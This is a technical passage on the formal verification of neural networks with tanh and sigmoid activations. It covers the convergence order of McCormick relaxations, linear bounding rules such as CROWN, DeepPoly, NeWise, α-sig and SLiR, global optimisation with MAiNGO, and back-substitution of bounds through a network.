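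The excess can also be first order for products. If we again bound each factor of (1 + z)(1 − z) = 1 − z² on [−ε, ε] by its exact minimum and maximum, McCormick's product rule gives [(1 − ε)², (1 + ε)²], but the true range is [1 − ε², 1]. The upper end is too high by 2ε + ε² and the lower end is too low by 2ε − 2ε².

In both examples, the bounds are exact where the pieces reach their extremes and poor everywhere else, but the sum or product reaches its extremes at other points. A guarantee about the largest gap anywhere in the box covers those points, unlike a guarantee about the ranges of the pieces.

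### What each operation does to the order

| Operation | Hausdorff order of the result | Pointwise order of the result |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ + g₂ | may be 1, however high β₁ and β₂ are | min(γ₁, γ₂) |
| g₁ · g₂ | may be 1, however high β₁ and β₂ are | min(γ₁, γ₂, 2) |
| F(f) | min(β_T, β_F) | min(γ_f, γ_F) |

Here β_T is the Hausdorff order of the interval T. The rules for products and compositions assume that the functions are Lipschitz and that the intervals have order at least one, which interval arithmetic provides.

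The rule for sums follows from adding the two gaps at each point. Products are limited to order 2 because the derivation of their rule drops the term (g₁ − a₁)(g₂ − a₂). Each factor can be as large as a constant times w, so the term can be of size w² even if the relaxations of g₁ and g₂ are exact. For z · z on [−ε, ε], with both factors relaxed exactly, the lower function at 0 is −ε², which is w²/4 too low.

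For compositions, the two columns of the table differ in how they use T. The error in the computed range comes partly from the excess of the outer function F on T, and partly from the amount by which T overshoots the true range of f, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of F. If T comes from interval arithmetic, the second part is of size w, so the guaranteed Hausdorff order is one, no matter how good the relaxation of f is.

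The pointwise argument avoids this. At a point x, the middle value that enters Fᵘ differs from f(x) by at most the gap of f's relaxation there, so the error has two parts:

(Lipschitz constant of F) · (gap of f at x) + (largest gap of F's relaxation on T).

Only the length of T matters. A first-order interval has length at most C · w for some constant C, and a second-order relaxation of F has a gap of at most a constant times the square of that length. Both parts are then of size w². A network can therefore use plain interval arithmetic for its pre-activation intervals and still have second-order output bounds.

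Two examples from the paper show the difference. Let f(z) = z − z² − ¼ on [½ − ε, ½ + ε], where its true range is [−ε², 0]. Interval arithmetic treats z and z² as unrelated and gives the much wider interval T = [−2ε − ε², 2ε − ε²]. Now take F(x) = |x|. The tightest concave function above |x| on T is the secant, whose height near x = 0 is about 2ε. The computed maximum of |f| is 2ε, although the true maximum is ε². For box width w = 2ε, the excess is w − w²/4, which is first order.

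With F(x) = x² and the same T, the secant is about 4ε² near x = 0. The computed maximum is 4ε² + ε⁴ and the true maximum is ε⁴, so the excess is exactly w². The absolute value has a corner at 0, so the gap between it and its secant is proportional to the length of T, whereas for a smooth function the gap is proportional to the square of that length.

### How much a loose interval costs

The length of T does not change the order for smooth activations, but it affects the prefactor. For example, suppose g feeds into a third tanh neuron, giving tanh(g(x)), on a small box around x = 0. Interval arithmetic bounds g within 0.42w on each side of g(0). Tanh is convex there, so the upper function is a secant, which exceeds tanh by 0.067w² in the middle of the interval. The relaxation of g adds another 0.024w², for a total excess of 0.090w². About three quarters of this comes from the loose interval.

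If T instead runs from the minimum to the maximum of g's own relaxation, its length is only about 0.12w². The secant's contribution is then negligible, and the excess falls to 0.024w². The boxes can be almost twice as wide for the same tolerance, which reduces the number of boxes in a uniform grid over five inputs by a factor of nearly 30.

Computing these better intervals exactly requires solving two convex minimisation problems for every intermediate quantity. Najman and Mitsos (2017), in *Tighter McCormick Relaxations through Subgradient Propagation*, propose a heuristic that needs less computation. It takes the tangent to each relaxing function at one point of the box, usually the middle, finds the tangent's lowest or highest value over the box, and keeps that value if it improves on the interval already known. For z − z² on [−0.5, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1], the tangents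 at the midpoint give [−0.75, 0.5625], and the exact range is [−0.75, 0.25]. The heuristic does not always improve the interval, because a tangent can give a worse bound than the one already known. In many of their test problems it made the relaxations much tighter and also reduced the total computing time.

The same accounting applies to a deep network. Suppose the absolute weights into each neuron add up to S, the previous layer's relaxations have prefactor K, and the neuron's pre-activation interval has length C · w. Since tanh has slope at most 1, the two-part error above gives

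new K ≤ S · K + 0.096 · C².

With interval arithmetic, C can grow by a factor of S at each layer, so K can grow by a factor of about S². For S = 3 and ten layers of weights, the last one linear, K reaches about 1.7 × 10⁸. The number of boxes along each side of the region depends on √K. Here √K is about 13,000, and it roughly triples with each further layer. The first-order prefactor 3¹⁰ from the previous section also triples with each layer. In this worst case, second-order convergence improves the dependence on the tolerance from 1/ε to 1/√ε per input but does not slow the growth with depth. Tighter intervals slow that growth, as do neurons whose inputs are far from zero, where tanh is nearly flat.

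### The ceiling of two, and envelopes that reach it

The chord argument in the first section showed that a function of one input with second derivative at least M > 0 always has a pointwise gap of at least M · w²/8. Bompadre and Mitsos extend this to any number of inputs. If a twice-differentiable function f is not linear, its second derivative is nonzero at some point x₀ in some direction. Suppose this second derivative is at least M > 0 throughout a small neighbourhood of x₀. If it is negative, the upper and lower functions swap roles. A cube of side w centred at x₀ contains the two points at distance w/2 from x₀ in that direction and its opposite.

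Along the segment between them, f is a function of one variable with second derivative at least M, and the upper function is still concave. The chord argument therefore applies, and the upper function exceeds f by at least M · w²/8 at x₀.

Convex envelopes of smooth functions reach convergence order two. For one input on an interval [a, b] of width w = b − a, suppose |f″| is at most M. Adding the parabola (M/2)(x − a)(x − b) to f gives a function with a nonnegative second derivative, which is therefore convex. The parabola is zero at the ends and negative between them, so the sum never exceeds f and is at most M · w²/8 below it. The convex envelope is at least as tight, so its gap is also at most M · w²/8. With several inputs, adding one parabola for each coordinate gives a convex relaxation in the same way, a construction known as αBB. Both halves of the argument give the same constant,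 M · w²/8.

Together with the rules for sums, products and compositions, this implies that the relaxation of a whole formula has pointwise order two if all elementary functions in it are smooth and the relaxation uses their envelopes, as McCormick originally proposed. This result covers tanh and sigmoid networks of any depth.

The envelope of the whole network has the same minimum as the network, so its range excess, the measure that branch and bound uses, is zero. But finding that envelope is in general as hard as minimising the network.

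### Replacing the curves by tangents

A McCormick relaxation is convex but usually curved, so finding its minimum takes an iterative solver. A tangent plane to the lower function is also a valid lower bound, because a convex function is never below its tangents. The plane's minimum over a box is at a corner, and the signs of its slopes determine which one. The plane gives a looser bound, and using it might also lower the order of convergence by one.

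*Convergence of Subtangent-Based Relaxations of Nonlinear Programs* (2019) starts from a result by Khan that tangents to a relaxation preserve second-order convergence if the function has a locally Lipschitz gradient and each tangent touches the relaxation near enough to the middle of the box. The point of contact must lie in a copy of the box shrunk about its midpoint by a fixed factor less than one, so the midpoint itself always qualifies.

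With one input, the reason is short. Let l be a convex function below f, with gap at most K · w², let L be a Lipschitz constant for the derivative of f, and let the tangent touch l at the midpoint c with slope s. At the right end of the box the tangent is still below f, so

l(c) + s · w/2 ≤ f(c) + f′(c) · w/2 + L · w²/8.

Since f(c) − l(c) is at most K · w², the slope s can exceed f′(c) by at most a constant times w, and the same inequality at the left end shows that s can fall below f′(c) by no more than that. Over a distance of w/2, a slope error of order w produces an error of order w², and the total gap between the tangent and f is at most (2K + L/4) · w². If the tangent touches l at an end of the box instead, the other end limits s on one side only, and s may be wrong by any amount on the other side. Khan gives a counterexample in which second-order convergence fails for this reason,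 but also shows that it holds for a tangent at any point if the derivatives of the relaxations behave uniformly over all boxes.

In the running example, replacing both relaxing functions of g by their tangents at x = 0 raises the range excess only slightly, from 0.156 to 0.179 at w = 2 and from 0.0398 to 0.0429 at w = 1. As w shrinks, the constant tends to 0.040 with or without the tangents.

The 2019 paper extends the result to several tangents. Taking the highest tangent at each point gives a tighter, piecewise linear bound, which a linear program can minimize. This bound keeps second-order convergence as long as one of the tangents is taken at a central point, since the others can only raise it. If the problem has constraints beyond the box, second-order convergence can fail even when every relaxation has it, and the paper gives conditions that prevent this. Verifying a network over a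 plain box involves no such constraints.

### Measured slopes and large boxes

Bompadre and Mitsos check the theory on three small functions: the product (z − z²)(log z + e⁻ᶻ) around z = 0.5, exp(1 − z²) around 0, and the two-variable Goldstein–Price polynomial. In the second, they write 1 − z² as a product to imitate how relaxations weaken in complicated formulas. In all three cases, the excess of interval arithmetic has slope 1 on a log-log plot, and the excess of McCormick's bound has slope 2. They describe the examples as illustrations, not as a definitive comparison of methods.

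They also point out that the whole theory concerns the limit of small boxes. A branch-and-bound solver benefits at least as much from tight bounds on large boxes, which let it discard big parts of the region early. They suggest studying how the error grows as the box gets larger.

The deep network above shows how small boxes may have to be before the convergence order is informative. The network's output is a weighted sum of tanh values with absolute weights adding up to 3, so it always lies in an interval of length 6. The guarantee K · w² with K = 1.7 × 10⁸ is smaller than 6 only when w is below about 0.0002. On larger boxes the order gives no information, and how good the relaxation is depends on the shape of the envelopes and the tightness of the intervals.

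### Outer functions of several variables

McCormick's composition rule allows only one inner function. Tsoukalas and Mitsos extended it in 2014 to compositions F(f₁, …, f_m) with several inner functions. Najman and Mitsos derived the convergence order of the extended rule in *Convergence analysis of multivariate McCormick relaxations* (2016). As before, it is the smaller of the order of the inner intervals and the order of the outer function's relaxation. The Hausdorff version of this result also needs a condition on how well the intervals enclose the inner functions' values.

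The newer relaxations are never looser than the original ones and can be strictly tighter for products, minima, maxima and fractions. In *Mccormick Relaxations*, a conference summary of the same work, Najman and Mitsos (2015) report that the convergence order is the same for sums but can be higher for products and minima than with the one-variable rule.

The property for a classifier contains such a maximum, over the scores of the rival classes. With the one-variable rules, a solver has to write the larger of a and b as (a + b + |a − b|)/2, and the corner of the absolute value can reduce the order to one wherever two rival scores are close. A verifier can avoid the maximum by checking each rival class separately. The difference between two scores is smooth, so second-order convergence is possible again, but the verifier needs one run per rival.

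### Optimising over trained tanh networks

In *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018) used these relaxations to find guaranteed global minima of trained tanh networks. Chemical engineers often fit such a network to data from a plant or a simulation and then look for the best operating point. Verification also needs a proven minimum.

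Schweidtmann and Mitsos's solver, MAiNGO, splits only the network's inputs and does not treat the neurons as variables, whereas general-purpose solvers of the time gave each neuron its own variables and equations. On each box, MAiNGO uses the envelopes of tanh to build relaxations layer by layer, takes tangents to them at the centre of the box and solves the resulting linear program. Schweidtmann and Mitsos also prove that these relaxations of a tanh network are continuously differentiable, which is not true of McCormick relaxations in general.

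The first test was a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 47 neurons, trained to imitate a function with several local minima on a square of side 6. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, MAiNGO found the minimum and proved it optimal in 0.44 seconds and 207 iterations. When the same solver treated every neuron as a variable, the problem grew from 2 variables to 101 and took 84 seconds. BARON, a widely used general-purpose solver, had no tanh function, so it needed a formula in exponentials. It took 21 seconds with the best formula and gave no answer after 100,000 seconds with the worst.

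Schweidtmann and Mitsos ran the same exponential formulas in MAiNGO. The formulas all equal tanh exactly, and the propagation rules give each of them second-order relaxations, so the differences come from the constants.

| How MAiNGO relaxes tanh(x) | Iterations | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | 8,825 | 18.61 |
| (e²ˣ − 1) / (e²ˣ + 1) | 17,785 | 23.06 |
| (1 − e⁻²ˣ) / (1 + e⁻²ˣ) | 11,857 | 10.50 |
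| 1 − 2 / (e²ˣ + 1) | 933 | 0.73 |
| Envelope of tanh | 207 | 0.44 |

The fourth formula is by far the best, probably because x appears in it only once, so no cancellation between occurrences of x is lost. In a second test, on a small network with three inputs that modelled a fermentation process, the first formula took 60.8 million iterations and the envelope took 57 iterations. The order and dimension were the same for both, so the prefactor accounts for this millionfold difference.

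Branch and bound also improves on a uniform grid. For the 47-neuron network, a second-order grid with prefactor K would need 36 · K/10⁻⁴ = 360,000 · K boxes. MAiNGO needed 207 iterations, although it also shrinks boxes by other means between splits.

Solution time increased more with depth than with width. MAiNGO solved networks with one hidden layer and up to 700 neurons in less than 10 seconds on a single processor thread. With 20 neurons per layer, the time grew roughly exponentially as the number of hidden layers increased from one to six. The recursion for K above predicts this kind of growth, because each layer multiplies the prefactor and so reduces the box width at which the bounds become useful.

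The hardest test was a model of a chemical plant that produces cumene. It had only five inputs but combined 14 networks of 10 to 20 neurons each. MAiNGO had not solved it after 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours), when the gap between the best value found and the proven lower bound was still 8 × 10¹⁰. A variant that skipped the local search for good points ran 12.9 million iterations and reduced the gap to 10⁵, nine orders of magnitude above the tolerance. Schweidtmann and Mitsos suspect that the relaxations become too weak as they are propagated through so many networks and equations.

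## Straight-line bounds on one sigmoid or tanh neuron

Most current verifiers bound each activation by two straight lines, one above and one below, to avoid the iterative solver that curved McCormick relaxations need. The lines are valid on the neuron's pre-activation interval, the range of values that can enter the activation function. Several lines on each side would fit the curve more closely, but the number of constraints would then grow exponentially from layer to layer, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*.

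The usual straight-line bounds all have pointwise convergence order two, so their error on an interval of width w is at most a constant times w². The constants differ by a factor of up to four on intervals that do not contain 0 and by more on intervals around 0.

Here f is the activation function, [l, u] is the pre-activation interval and M is the largest value of |f″|. For tanh, M is 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770, reached at about ±0.66. For the sigmoid σ, it is 0.096, reached at about ±1.32. Since tanh(y) = 2σ(2y) − 1, a tanh neuron is a sigmoid neuron with its input and output weights doubled, so the smaller M does not make sigmoid networks easier to verify. Doubling the input multiplies the second derivative by four and doubling the output multiplies it by two, which turns 0.096 into 0.770.

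### Intervals on one side of zero

Tanh and the sigmoid are concave for positive inputs and convex for negative ones. If l ≥ 0, f is concave on the interval, so the lower line is the secant through the two ends of the curve and the upper line is a tangent at some point d. If the interval lies on the negative side, the upper line is the secant and the lower line is a tangent.

At a point t, the secant lies below the curve by

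½ · |f″(ξ)| · (t − l)(u − t)

for some ξ in the interval. The product (t − l)(u − t) is largest in the middle, where it is w²/4, which gives the M · w²/8 used in the previous section. The tangent lies above the curve by

½ · |f″(ξ)| · (t − d)²,

which is largest at the end farther from d. If d is the midpoint, that end is w/2 away and the gap is at most M · w²/8. If d is an endpoint, the other end is w away and the gap is at most M · w²/2.

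No line can improve on the factor 1/8. The chord argument in the first section proves this for the lower line. An upper line touches the curve at least w/2 from one end of the interval. If |f″| is at least m on the interval, the line is at least m · w²/8 above the curve at that end.

The first neuron of the running example, tanh(1 + x), receives values in [1 − w/2, 1 + w/2]. The table gives the largest gap for each line, divided by w².

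| w | Secant | Tangent at midpoint | Tangent at right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.089 | 0.262 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.292 |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.315 |

All three columns approach nonzero limits, so all three lines have order two. The limits are |f″(1)|/8 = 0.080 for the first two and |f″(1)|/2 = 0.320 for the third. On small intervals, the error depends on the local value of |f″|, which falls quickly once tanh flattens out. It is 0.14 at an input of 2 and 0.02 at 3, so neurons with inputs far from zero contribute little error with any of these lines.

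### Intervals around the inflection point

At 0 the second derivative vanishes, and the gap shrinks faster. Near 0, tanh(y) is approximately y − y³/3. Take the interval [−r, r] with r = w/2. For the upper line, start at the left end of the curve and rotate the line until it touches the curve at some d > 0. A tangent to this cubic at d meets the cubic again at −2d, so a line through the left end touches at d = r/2. Its height above the cubic is

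(y − d)² · (y + 2d) / 3.

The gap reaches its maximum, r³/6, at y = −d and again at the right end, y = r. Since r = w/2, this maximum is w³/48. For the sigmoid, the cubic term is y³/48 instead of y³/3, so the maximum gap is w³/768. The lower line is the mirror image of the upper one.

The cubic rate holds for every interval that contains 0, since |f″| is at most 2w there, but the constant depends on where 0 lies in the interval. As 0 approaches the left end, so does the touching point, and the gap of this particular line rises from w³/48 to w³/3.

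Halving an interval centred on 0 therefore divides the error by eight, but the order of the scheme is still two, because the definition requires one constant K that works for every sub-interval, including those that do not contain 0. On [c, c + w] with a small fixed c > 0, |f″| is about 2c and the secant's gap is about c · w²/4. Dividing this gap by w³ gives c/(4w), which grows without limit as w shrinks, so no constant K makes K · w³ a valid bound on every sub-interval. A log-log plot for intervals centred on 0 would have slope three, for the same reason that the plot for z⁴ in the first section had slope four.

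Small boxes cluster around the input where the property comes closest to failing, so each neuron's interval shrinks toward the value the neuron receives at that input. Only a neuron that receives exactly 0 there keeps the cubic rate. Both neurons in the running example receive 1, so neither keeps it.

### The line rules of CROWN and DeepPoly

CROWN, a widely used method for carrying such lines through a network, comes from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Its rules for tanh and the sigmoid depend on the signs of l and u:

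- If the interval lies on one side of 0, one line is the secant and the other is a tangent at any point of the interval.
- If the interval contains 0, the upper line passes through the left end of the curve and touches it at some d ≥ 0, which a binary search finds. If d would fall beyond u, the upper line is the secant. The lower line follows the same rule from the right end.

CROWN's constant on one side of 0 can be anything from M/8 to M/2, depending on the choice of tangent point. In the CROWN paper's tests, activations such as tanh took only about 20% more computation than ReLU.

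DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr, Püschel and Vechev published in 2019, needs no search. On an interval that contains 0 it draws two parallel lines, the upper one through the right end of the curve and the lower one through the left end. Their common slope is the smaller of f′(l) and f′(u). On the positive side the lower line is the secant and the upper line is the tangent at u, which gives the constant M/2. On a centred interval [−r, r] the slope is about 1 − r², and the upper line is farthest from the curve at the left end, where the gap is

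2 tanh(r) − 2r(1 − r²) ≈ 4r³/3 = w³/6.

This is eight times the gap of CROWN's line. The table gives the largest gap for tanh on [−w/2, w/2].

| w | CROWN | w³/48 | DeepPoly | w³/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.167 | 0.683 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 0.0185 | 0.0208 | 0.138 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |

A wider gap on one neuron does not always give a worse bound on the output. An upper line through the right end of the curve reaches at most tanh(u) on the interval, whereas CROWN's upper line ends above tanh(u). For g(x) = tanh(1 + x) − 2 tanh(1 + x/2), though, the endpoint tangents give much worse bounds. The table shows the range excess of g on [−w/2, w/2] for each choice of upper line. The lower lines are always secants.

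| w | Best tangent points | Midpoint tangents | Right-end tangents | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.660 | 0.886 |
| 1 | 0.0398 | 0.0429 | 0.216 | 0.426 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0027 | 0.0420 |

As w shrinks, the excess approaches 0.280w² for the right-end tangents and 0.040w² for the midpoint tangents. The first is seven times the second, although the gaps on a single neuron differ only by a factor of four, because the curvature of g offsets part of each gap. For a tolerance of 0.001, the right-end tangents need 34 boxes across [−1, 1], compared with 13 for McCormick's bound. With five inputs, they need 2.3 × 10⁹ boxes, compared with 1.8 × 10⁷.

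### Which slopes keep the second order

All these rules have order two because the slope of each line is close to the slope of the curve. Suppose an upper line with slope s touches the curve at p. At any point t of the interval its gap is at most

|s − f′(p)| · w + M · w²/2.

If the slope error |s − f′(p)| is at most C · w for some constant C, the gap is at most (C + M/2) · w², which is second order. A line that touches the curve at an interior point has the curve's slope there, so its slope error is zero. The slope error can be nonzero only if the line touches the curve at an endpoint, and then only in one direction.

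Conversely, suppose s differs from f′ by at least c throughout the interval. Then f(t) − s · t rises or falls at a rate of at least c, so any valid bounding line with slope s is at least c · w from the curve at one end. If c stays fixed as w shrinks, the bound is therefore first order. For example, s = 0 gives the constants tanh(l) and tanh(u), the same bounds as interval arithmetic.

A verifier can make this mistake by reusing a slope that was good on a larger interval. For the upper bound of g on [−1, 1], the best upper line for tanh(1 + x) has slope 0.443, while the slope of tanh at 1 is 0.420. If the verifier keeps 0.443 on an interval of width 0.01 around 1, the gap is 0.023 · 0.01 = 0.00023, about 29 times the gap of the midpoint tangent. That ratio doubles each time the interval is halved.

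### The exact envelope compared with two lines

On the positive side, the convex envelope of tanh or the sigmoid is the secant and the concave envelope is the curve itself, as in the previous section. On an interval that contains 0, the concave envelope starts at the left end of the curve, follows CROWN's straight line to the touching point d, and then follows the curve to u. If the tangent at u passes through or below the left end of the curve, there is no such d inside the interval and the concave envelope is the secant. For tanh on small intervals, this happens when |l| is at least 2u. The convex envelope is built the same way, starting from the right end.

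When the interval lies on one side of 0, the secant and the midpoint tangent are parallel to leading order, about |f″| · w²/8 apart. The envelope, which is the region between the curve and its secant, has the same largest vertical distance but narrows to zero at the ends, so the area between the two lines is 1.5 times the envelope's area. With an endpoint tangent, the area is three times the envelope's. On an interval centred at 0, CROWN's upper line has the same largest gap from the curve as the concave envelope, w³/48, because the envelope includes the straight piece where that gap occurs.

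So the envelope changes the constant but not the order, in line with the ceiling of two on pointwise order. Adding more lines brings the bound closer to it. Sundar, Sanjeevi and Nagarajan (2020), in *Sequence of Polyhedral Relaxations for Nonlinear Univariate Functions*, work with one-variable functions in general optimisation problems. They cut the interval wherever the function changes from convex to concave, and enclose each piece in a triangle formed by its secant and the tangents at its two ends. On a piece [a, b], the triangle's vertical height is at most

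(b − a) · |f′(a) − f′(b)| / 4.

The slopes differ by at most M · (b − a), so the height is at most M · (b − a)²/4, which is half the bound for a single endpoint tangent with a secant. Sundar and colleagues repeatedly halve the piece with the largest bound. The number of halvings needed for a height below δ grows like 1/√δ. For tanh on [0, 2] with δ = 0.001, their formula gives at most 45 halvings. They also prove that the linear programs built from these triangles converge to the convex hull of the curve, the region between the two envelopes.

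### Area, parallel lines and exact endpoints

Since the order is fixed, verifiers can improve only the constant, and their designers have tried several definitions of the tightest pair of lines. VeriNet minimises the area between each line and the curve. The area under a line over [l, u] is w times its height at the midpoint, so the upper line with the least area is the one that is lowest at the midpoint. When l ≥ 0, this is the tangent at the midpoint, and on an interval centred at 0 it is CROWN's line. DeepCert, another verifier for S-shaped activations, uses the tangent parallel to the secant. On a small interval, this tangent touches the curve within order w² of the midpoint, so the two rules have the same leading constant.

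VeriNet and DeepCert also give similar results. Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared them on 20 sigmoid networks trained on small images. For 100 images per network, they computed the largest perturbation under which each tool could certify the classification. VeriNet had the larger average on 13 networks and DeepCert on 7, and the two averages never differed by more than about 3%.

A small example in the same paper shows that the least area can give the worse bound when the intervals are wide. The network has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two sigmoid neurons, and its weights work out to the output

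7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂).

The property is that the output is positive, and both neurons receive values in [−2, 2].

| Method | Output range | Proves the property |
|---|---|---|
| Least-area lines | [−0.079, 6.073] | no |
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.046, 6.046] | no |
| Tangents at the two endpoints | [0.177, 5.817] | yes |
| Lines found by search | [0.307, 5.693] | yes |
| True range | [0.334, 5.666] | yes |

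The minimum is at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the neuron with weight 7 has input −2 and the other has input 0. At −2 the least-area lower line is 0.055 below the sigmoid, and multiplying by the weight makes this gap 0.39. The tangent at the left endpoint is exact there. For the second neuron, the least-area line is 0.027 above the sigmoid at 0, and the endpoint tangent is much farther away. The search uses the endpoint tangent for the first neuron and the least-area line for the second, which gives a lower bound of 0.334 − 0.027 = 0.307. Interval arithmetic also gives a tighter bound than the least-area lines here. This would be impossible on small boxes, where the cancellation between neurons dominates.

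Because no rule for a single neuron wins everywhere, Zhang, Wu and colleagues define tightness by the output range of the whole network. For one hidden layer, a gradient search over the tangent points finds the best lines. For deeper networks the problem is not convex, and their tool, NeWise, uses a fixed rule based on k, the slope of the secant:

1. If f′(l) < k < f′(u), the upper line is the secant and the lower line is the tangent at l.
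2. If f′(u) < k < f′(l), the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the secant.
3. If both f′(l) and f′(u) are below k, the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the tangent at l.

These are DeepPoly's lines on the positive side and on centred intervals, with the same constants: M · w²/2 on the positive side and w³/6 on centred intervals. The rule makes the range excess of each neuron zero but leaves a larger pointwise gap. As the example z + (−z) showed, exact ranges for the parts do not guarantee a good range for the sum.

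They do if all the parts reach their extremes at the same input. This explains the condition in the NeWise paper's main theorem, which proves the rule optimal when all weights after the first layer are nonnegative and the first-layer weights from any one input all have the same sign. Every neuron then reaches its maximum at the same corner of the input box. But interval arithmetic is also exact in such a network, and evaluating the network at two opposite corners gives the output range. In the paper's example, where the negative weights in the small network above are made positive, the NeWise range is [1.430, 10.570], which equals the interval arithmetic result, [12σ(−2), 12σ(2)].

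NeWise increased the certified perturbation by up to 251% in the cases where its lines are provably the tightest. On convolutional networks the largest increase was 122%. Both figures are maxima over many networks. The tools it was compared with use lines that have smaller gaps on each neuron, so these gains are better evidence about wide intervals than about the limit of small boxes.

### Slopes chosen by optimisation

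A verifier can search for the line slopes that give the best output bound instead of setting them by a fixed rule. α-CROWN introduced this for ReLU neurons, whose lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. Every choice of valid lines gives a valid output bound, so the search can use gradient steps and stop at any time.

For a curved activation, changing the slope also changes the height at which the line is valid. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, found a formula for this height for the sigmoid. The slope of the sigmoid at x is 1/(2 + 2 cosh x). A tangent with slope α therefore touches it where cosh x = 1/(2α) − 1, that is at

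x = ± arcosh(1/(2α) − 1),

and crosses the vertical axis at σ(x) − αx. The positive x gives the upper line and the negative x the lower one. For α = 0.204 the upper line touches at 0.917 and crosses the axis at 0.527, which is the least-area line for [−2, 2] in the example above.

The method, called α-sig, also needs limits on the slope. For the upper line on an interval that contains 0, the flattest useful line is the tangent at u, and the steepest is the line through the left end that touches the curve. These are the NeWise and CROWN lines, so the search covers both rules and everything between them. After each gradient step, α-sig moves any slope outside its limits back to the nearest limit. It also rechecks whether each neuron needs its upper or lower line, because that depends on the sign of the neuron's multiplier in the output bound, and that sign can change as the slopes in later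 layers change.

If the search can use any tangent, it can do as well as the envelope. In the running example on [−1, 1], the upper bound on g combines a tangent to tanh(1 + x) with the secant of the second neuron, which has slope −0.443 after it is doubled and subtracted. The tangent at the midpoint, where 1 + x = 1, has slope 0.420, so the sum slopes slightly downward and its maximum is −0.583. Moving the tangent point to 1 + x = 0.965 raises the tangent's slope to 0.443, which cancels the secant's slope and lowers the bound to −0.605. McCormick's relaxation gives the same bound using the tanh curve itself instead of a tangent.

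### Shifting a line of any slope

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, make the idea work for almost any activation. Given a slope m, their method SLiR shifts the line upwards by

b(m) = the maximum of f(x) − m · x over [l, u],

which makes m · x + b(m) a valid upper line with nothing to spare. The minimum gives the lower line. For tanh, the maximum can only occur at l, at u or where the derivative equals m, which is at ± artanh(√(1 − m)). Checking these four points is enough. When an activation has no such formula, SLiR builds a piecewise linear function above it and one below it once, before the search begins, and shifts lines against those.

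This construction gives a valid bound for any slope, but some slopes are not useful. Kern and colleagues prove that if an upper line is steeper than the steepest part of the concave envelope, a line with the envelope's steepest slope is lower everywhere except possibly at the left end. A similar result holds for upper lines flatter than the flattest part of the envelope. SLiR therefore searches only between the envelope's flattest and steepest slopes, and updates these limits whenever the neuron's interval changes.

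This restriction also preserves second-order convergence. For positive inputs, the allowed slopes run from f′(u) to f′(l), a range no longer than M · w, so every allowed upper line satisfies the slope condition above and is within M · w²/2 of the curve. Searching over these lines can improve the constant on each neuron but cannot raise the order to three. The range of slopes also narrows as the boxes shrink, which is why the best tangent points and the midpoint tangents give g almost the same excess at w = 0.1.

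The reported results fit this pattern. Kern and colleagues tested SLiR and α-CROWN on sigmoid and tanh networks with six layers of 500 neurons, using 100 images of handwritten digits and perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. The SLiR rows use the exact formula for the shift.

| Method | Sigmoid: images certified | Sigmoid: time (s) | Tanh: images certified | Tanh: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
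| α-CROWN, starting lines | 27 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| α-CROWN, after optimisation | 33 | 3,185 | 20 | 3,579 |
| SLiR, starting lines | 29 | 205 | 16 | 201 |
| SLiR, after optimisation | 33 | 4,966 | 21 | 4,953 |

Optimisation doubled the number of images α-CROWN certified on the tanh network, but took nearly 200 times as long. SLiR chooses starting lines that minimise the area between them, and before any further optimisation these certified 16 tanh images instead of 10. On one wide tanh interval, the area between the starting lines is 7.48 for α-CROWN and 4.54 for SLiR. After optimisation, the two methods differ by one image on the tanh network and none on the sigmoid network, so the choice of parameterisation matters little once both search over nearly the same lines.

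The paper's larger gains are for other activations. Unlike tanh, these had poor lines before. The largest gain is for LiSHT, the function x · tanh(x), where SLiR certified 86 images, 7.8 times as many as the 11 certified by an earlier method that computes its lines from precomputed templates. Across the six activations in that part of the study, optimisation helped more on the handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For LogLog, one of the six, the number of certified images rose from 23 to 32 on the digits and from 26 to 28 on CIFAR-10. Kern and colleagues suggest that the pre-activation intervals were wider on the digits, which left a wider range of slopes to search.

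A verifier that splits its boxes must divide its time between choosing slopes and splitting. Replacing the worst endpoint tangent with the best tangent reduces a neuron's largest gap by a factor of about four, and so does halving its interval. Halving can be repeated, but with d inputs each round multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d.

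## Linear bounds carried through a whole network

A verifier turns the two lines per neuron into a bound on the network's output by back-substitution. It starts at the output, replaces each activation with one of its lines, and works backwards until only the inputs remain. CROWN and DeepPoly work this way. For any fixed smooth network, the bound has convergence order two if the lines follow the rules of the last section. The prefactor depends on the weights, the number of inputs and the depth, and it can be very large.

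### The backward pass

Let zᵢ be the value that enters neuron i and aᵢ = tanh(zᵢ) its output. An upper bound on the output f over a box takes five steps:

1. Compute a pre-activation interval for every neuron and choose an upper and a lower line for tanh on it.
2. Write the output as f = Σ cᵢaᵢ + b, where the sum runs over the last hidden layer.
3. Replace aᵢ by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the z values that is never below f.
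4. Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute these sums and collect terms, which gives every neuron in that layer a new coefficient. Repeat step 3 for that layer, and continue until only the inputs are left.
5. The result is a linear function U(x). Its maximum over the box is its value at the centre plus, for each input, half the side length times the absolute value of the slope.

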